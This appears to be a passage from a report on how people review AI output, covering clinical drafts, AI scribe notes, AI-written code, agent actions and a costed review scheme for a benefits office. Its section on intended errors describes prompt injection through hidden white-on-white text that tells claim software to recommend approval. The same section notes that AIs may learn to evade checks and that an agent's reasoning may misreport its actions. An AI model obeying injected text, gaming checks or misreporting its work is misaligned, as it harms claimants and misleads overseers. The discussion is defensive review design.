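A quick check works no better on many other AI drafts than on translations. In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinics in the Baltimore and Washington area used AI drafts to answer patients' messages. PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* reports that each doctor saw 18 messages and that four of the drafts contained errors. The researchers looked at whether the doctors' edits removed the errors. Most doctors missed critical mistakes, according to the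 trade magazine Medical Economics.

Unlike a monolingual reader of a translation, these doctors had the knowledge needed to check the drafts, so the result is hard to attribute to a lack of expertise. The study was small and its setting artificial, and doctors may be more careful in practice, with patients they know. They may also be less careful at the end of a long day, when far fewer than four drafts in 18 are wrong and further checking seems unnecessary.

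Careful editing could take as much time as an AI draft saves. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) reports on a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 primary care conversations. The drafts often missed the clinical context, and in some cases could add to the doctors' editing. The Commission's translators had the same trouble with Systran in the early 1980s. If a draft has to save time to be worth using, the easiest way to save it is to check less.

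### The fall from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent

*For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on software that listens to a consultation and drafts the medical notes. It reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. This much more encouraging figure sounds like strong evidence that a doctor can safely check a draft and sign it.

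The figure comes from a study of a different subject, *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018). In 2016, 144 doctors dictated 217 notes, and speech recognition software turned the recordings into text. A professional transcriptionist edited each text before the doctor reviewed and signed it. The researchers counted an error as clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone interpreted the note, such as "the patient did agree" where the doctor had said "disagreed".

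| Stage | Notes with a clinically significant error | Share of notes, per cent | Number of such errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 138 | 63.6 | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 | 14.7 | 41 |
| After the doctor signed | 17 | 7.8 | 21 |

The transcriptionists reduced the number of significant errors by 91 per cent, and the doctors then roughly halved what was left. So the figure is good evidence for a full edit by a trained person followed by a second look from the author, but a hospital can learn very little from it about a doctor checking a draft alone.

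Some doctors also seem to have barely looked at the notes they signed. When transcriptionists couldn't make out a word, they left a visible blank, marked with a row of question marks, for the doctor to fill in. Sixteen signed notes still had these blanks, and in three of them the missing word was clinically significant. Such blanks are far easier to spot than a fluent mistake. Zhou and colleagues warn that errors may increase if hospitals leave all the editing to clinicians who don't have time for it.

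Newer software both transcribes and selects what goes into the notes, which creates more opportunities to leave something out. O'Kane and colleagues cite research in which 1.47 per cent of the sentences in AI-written notes contained invented information, and the notes omitted relevant information from 3.45 per cent of the sentences in the transcripts. About 44 per cent of the inventions and 16.7 per cent of the omissions could have caused major harm.

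The omissions matter more than those last two percentages suggest, because a conversation is usually much longer than the notes. Suppose a transcript has 100 sentences and the notes have 20. On average, 100 × 0.0345 × 0.167 = 0.58 omissions and 20 × 0.0147 × 0.44 = 0.13 inventions could cause major harm. A doctor who reads only the notes could catch the inventions but would have to remember the conversation to notice the omissions.

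An organisation could set a quality threshold for notes like these, since Zhou and colleagues had categories of error and a definition of harm. Checking whether notes meet it would be about as hard as it is for translations. When the study's two annotators checked the same notes, each missed around 22 per cent of the errors the other had found.

### Reviewing AI-written code

Unlike prose, code can be tested by running it, but a program that works can still be insecure. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 47 people programming tasks that involved security. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without, and were more likely to believe that their code was secure. The assistant was an early one, and current models write much better code. The overconfidence is still worrying, because someone who believes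 the code is secure has little reason to look for a problem.

The choice of reviewer therefore matters as much as the time they spend. IMDA warns that people who have an agent write software for them may lack the expertise to judge it. They are in much the same position as a client who can't read the translation, and they can learn only that the program appears to work by testing the buttons.

### When there is no source text

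A post-editor can compare a translation with its source and usually tell whether something is missing. Other outputs vary a lot in this respect:

| Output | What a reviewer can compare it with |
|---|---|
| Dictated note | The recording |
| Notes from a consultation | The recording, if the clinic keeps it |
| Summary | The original document |
| Web page about a benefit | The regulations |
| Answer to a patient | The patient's records and medical knowledge |
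| Advice on which office to close | Figures for some of the facts, and nothing for the conclusion |

A summary is harder to check than a translation. It is supposed to leave things out, so "no omissions" can't be the rule, and the reviewer has to judge whether the reader needed what is missing. That means reading the whole original, which uses up most of the time the summary saved. It would be better to decide in advance what every summary of a certain kind must include. For a complaint, that might be who complained, about whom, what happened and what the complainant wants. The reviewer can then look for those four things in the original.

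Clinics can also lose the source, because some products delete the recording of a consultation. O'Kane and colleagues describe automatic deletion as preferable where appropriate, presumably for privacy. In one test they cite, software changed an instruction to wear an orthodontic facemask for at least 16 hours a day to at least ten minutes. An orthodontist would know that was wrong, but a plausible error such as 12 hours might go unnoticed if the review took place after the recording was deleted. The doctor should check doses and times while the recording still exists.

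A reviewer can verify every fact in a piece of advice and still miss a bad conclusion. Suppose a model recommends closing the smallest of three offices because it has the highest cost per visitor. The rent and visitor numbers are correct, but the advice leaves out that the nearest alternative is two hours away by bus. A reviewer counting errors would find none, because no sentence is false. It is safer for someone to list the main considerations before reading the advice, then check whether the advice covers them. This takes nearly as long as doing the analysis, which is a reason to use it only for important decisions.

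### When the output is an action

A translator can correct a leaflet before it is published, but when an agent sends a letter or moves money, the action has already taken effect by the time anyone reads the record. A wrongly scheduled meeting is easy to move, as IMDA points out, but an email to someone outside the organisation is much harder to take back. If an agent sent the police a false tip, for example, officers might question an innocent person before anyone noticed the mistake.

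With agents, review has to happen before the action, as it did with the printed card for police who want to search a car. One person can approve a plan or a type of action in advance, and another can approve each risky step. IMDA recommends enforcing these limits in the system itself, for example by giving an agent no means of deleting a database. A written instruction not to delete anything is weaker because the agent may not follow it. If the approver is unavailable, the system should block the action.

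Approving an action also takes different skills from correcting a text. A post-editor has the finished sentence in front of them, but someone approving a computer command has to predict what it will do. Tencent's coding agent therefore explains complex commands in plain language, including their side effects. This helps if the explanation is right, but like a translation, it can read well and still be inaccurate, so anyone approving a dangerous command still needs to understand the command itself.

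Mistakes also build on each other. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will complete 20 steps without an error only 82 per cent of the time (0.99²⁰). A mistake in the second sentence of a translation usually affects only that sentence, but an agent that misreads a stock figure at the second step may order the wrong quantity, pay for it and tell the warehouse to make room. Checking the figure would have taken a few seconds, so it makes sense to check early, before later steps depend on the result.

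The lower review levels therefore mean something different for agents. In a light post-edit, a person checks the meaning of the whole text, but in light review of an agent, a person normally sees only some of its actions, or sees them afterwards. An organisation that borrows the word "light" from translation should specify which actions nobody will check.

### Errors that someone intends

Machine translation errors, such as a dropped "not", are not designed to get past the post-editor, and they occur in the same places whether or not anyone checks for them. This is why a random sample gives useful information about the rest of a text, and why planted errors can show how much a reviewer misses.

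In other AI systems, people can cause errors deliberately. IMDA warns that outsiders can hide instructions in the material an agent reads, a technique called prompt injection. Someone claiming a benefit could attach a letter with hidden white-on-white text that tells the software to recommend approval. If claimants discover that officers read only claims above 5,000 euros, some will ask for 4,900. The office could sample a thousand ordinary claims, find nothing wrong and still pay the doctored ones.

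A model may also learn to get around a check on its own if its training rewarded it for passing. The closest parallel in translation is a system that uses a quality scorer to choose its output. Agents have more ways to get around checks because they can act on their surroundings, and IMDA cautions that an agent's written reasoning may not faithfully explain what it did. Reviewers should compare an agent's work with the evidence and not rely on the agent's own account.

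The translation model is therefore a decent guide to reviewing drafts but a poor one to supervising agents that could gain from avoiding review. For those agents, unpredictable checks and strict limits on what they can access are more useful than careful editing of their output.

### A scheme for a benefits office

Suppose a city office pays housing benefit and uses AI for three jobs: summarising reports and emails so that staff can decide what to read, drafting web pages for the public, and recommending whether to approve each claim. The numbers in this example are invented.

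| | Internal summaries | Web pages | Benefit decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review level | None | Full | Full, with a second reviewer for refusals, cuts and demands for repayment |
| Quality threshold | A main point is wrong or missing in at most 5 per cent, and no critical errors | No wrong amount, deadline, condition or contact, and at most 5 minor errors per 1,000 words | No wrong result or amount |
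| Check | Compare 60 random summaries a month with the originals | Trace every fact to the regulations before publication | A different officer decides 50 random cases a month again, without seeing the first result |
| Trigger for more review | Someone wants to use a summary in a decision about a person | The rules change, or two readers make the same mistake | One confirmed error that harmed a claimant, new software, or a new group of claimants |

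The office produces 2,000 internal summaries a month. Comparing 60 of them with the original reports, at ten minutes each, takes ten hours and costs 400 euros at 40 euros an hour. Checking them all would cost more than 13,000 euros, mostly to prevent someone from reading the wrong report. The sample gives only a rough estimate of the error rate. If 3 of the 60 are faulty, the sample's error rate is within the office's limit of 5 per cent, but the true rate could be as high as 14 per cent. That is acceptable as long as staff use the summaries only to decide what to read.

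The trigger for full review matters more than the sample of outputs checked. Once an officer uses a summary of a claimant's emails to judge the claim, someone has to read the emails. Under the Canadian guide, the rules for decisions would then apply to the summary.

**Web pages.** A page about applying for the benefit has 5,000 readers. If it gives the wrong deadline and 20 of them each miss a month's payment of 300 euros, they lose 6,000 euros in total. A check by someone who knows the regulations takes an hour and a half and costs 60 euros, so it is worth the money if it reduces the chance of such an error by at least one percentage point. For the most important pages, the office should also ask a few members of the public to work out from the page when they would have to apply.

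For benefit decisions, an officer reads the evidence and records a provisional result before seeing the software's recommendation. This takes 20 minutes longer than checking the recommendation and costs about 13 euros more. A wrongful refusal that lasts eight months until an appeal costs the claimant 2,400 euros, so the extra time pays for itself if it prevents one such refusal in 180 cases. If the recommendation differs from the officer's result, the officer goes back to the evidence. Using the software to check the officer's result is probably better than having the officer check the software's.

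Officers need to read approvals as well as refusals, because an approval for too little money is also an error. Having them read only the claims that the software flags as doubtful would be cheaper, but the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, rejects a similar shortcut in recruitment, where it says human involvement must cover every candidate and not just those with high scores.

The office shouldn't judge its officers by how often they disagree with the software. IMDA suggests tracking this override rate, since a low rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping. But if the software is wrong in 8 of 400 cases, an excellent officer will override it 8 times, and a careless officer might also override it 8 times, but in the wrong cases. Edit distance has the same weakness. A better test is to add a few invented claims with known mistakes and see whether officers catch them, while making sure that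 no real person gets a letter about these claims.

Even if all 50 results in a monthly recheck match, the true error rate could be around 6 per cent. After six months without a mismatch, or 300 cases, the office could be fairly confident that the rate is below about 1 per cent, provided the second officers don't make the same mistakes as the first.

Claimants can catch errors that readers of a translation usually can't, because they know their own rent and income. The decision letter should list the figures the office used and include instructions for correcting them. A claimant whose income is listed as 2,100 euros instead of 1,200 can spot the mistake and phone before the first wrong payment.
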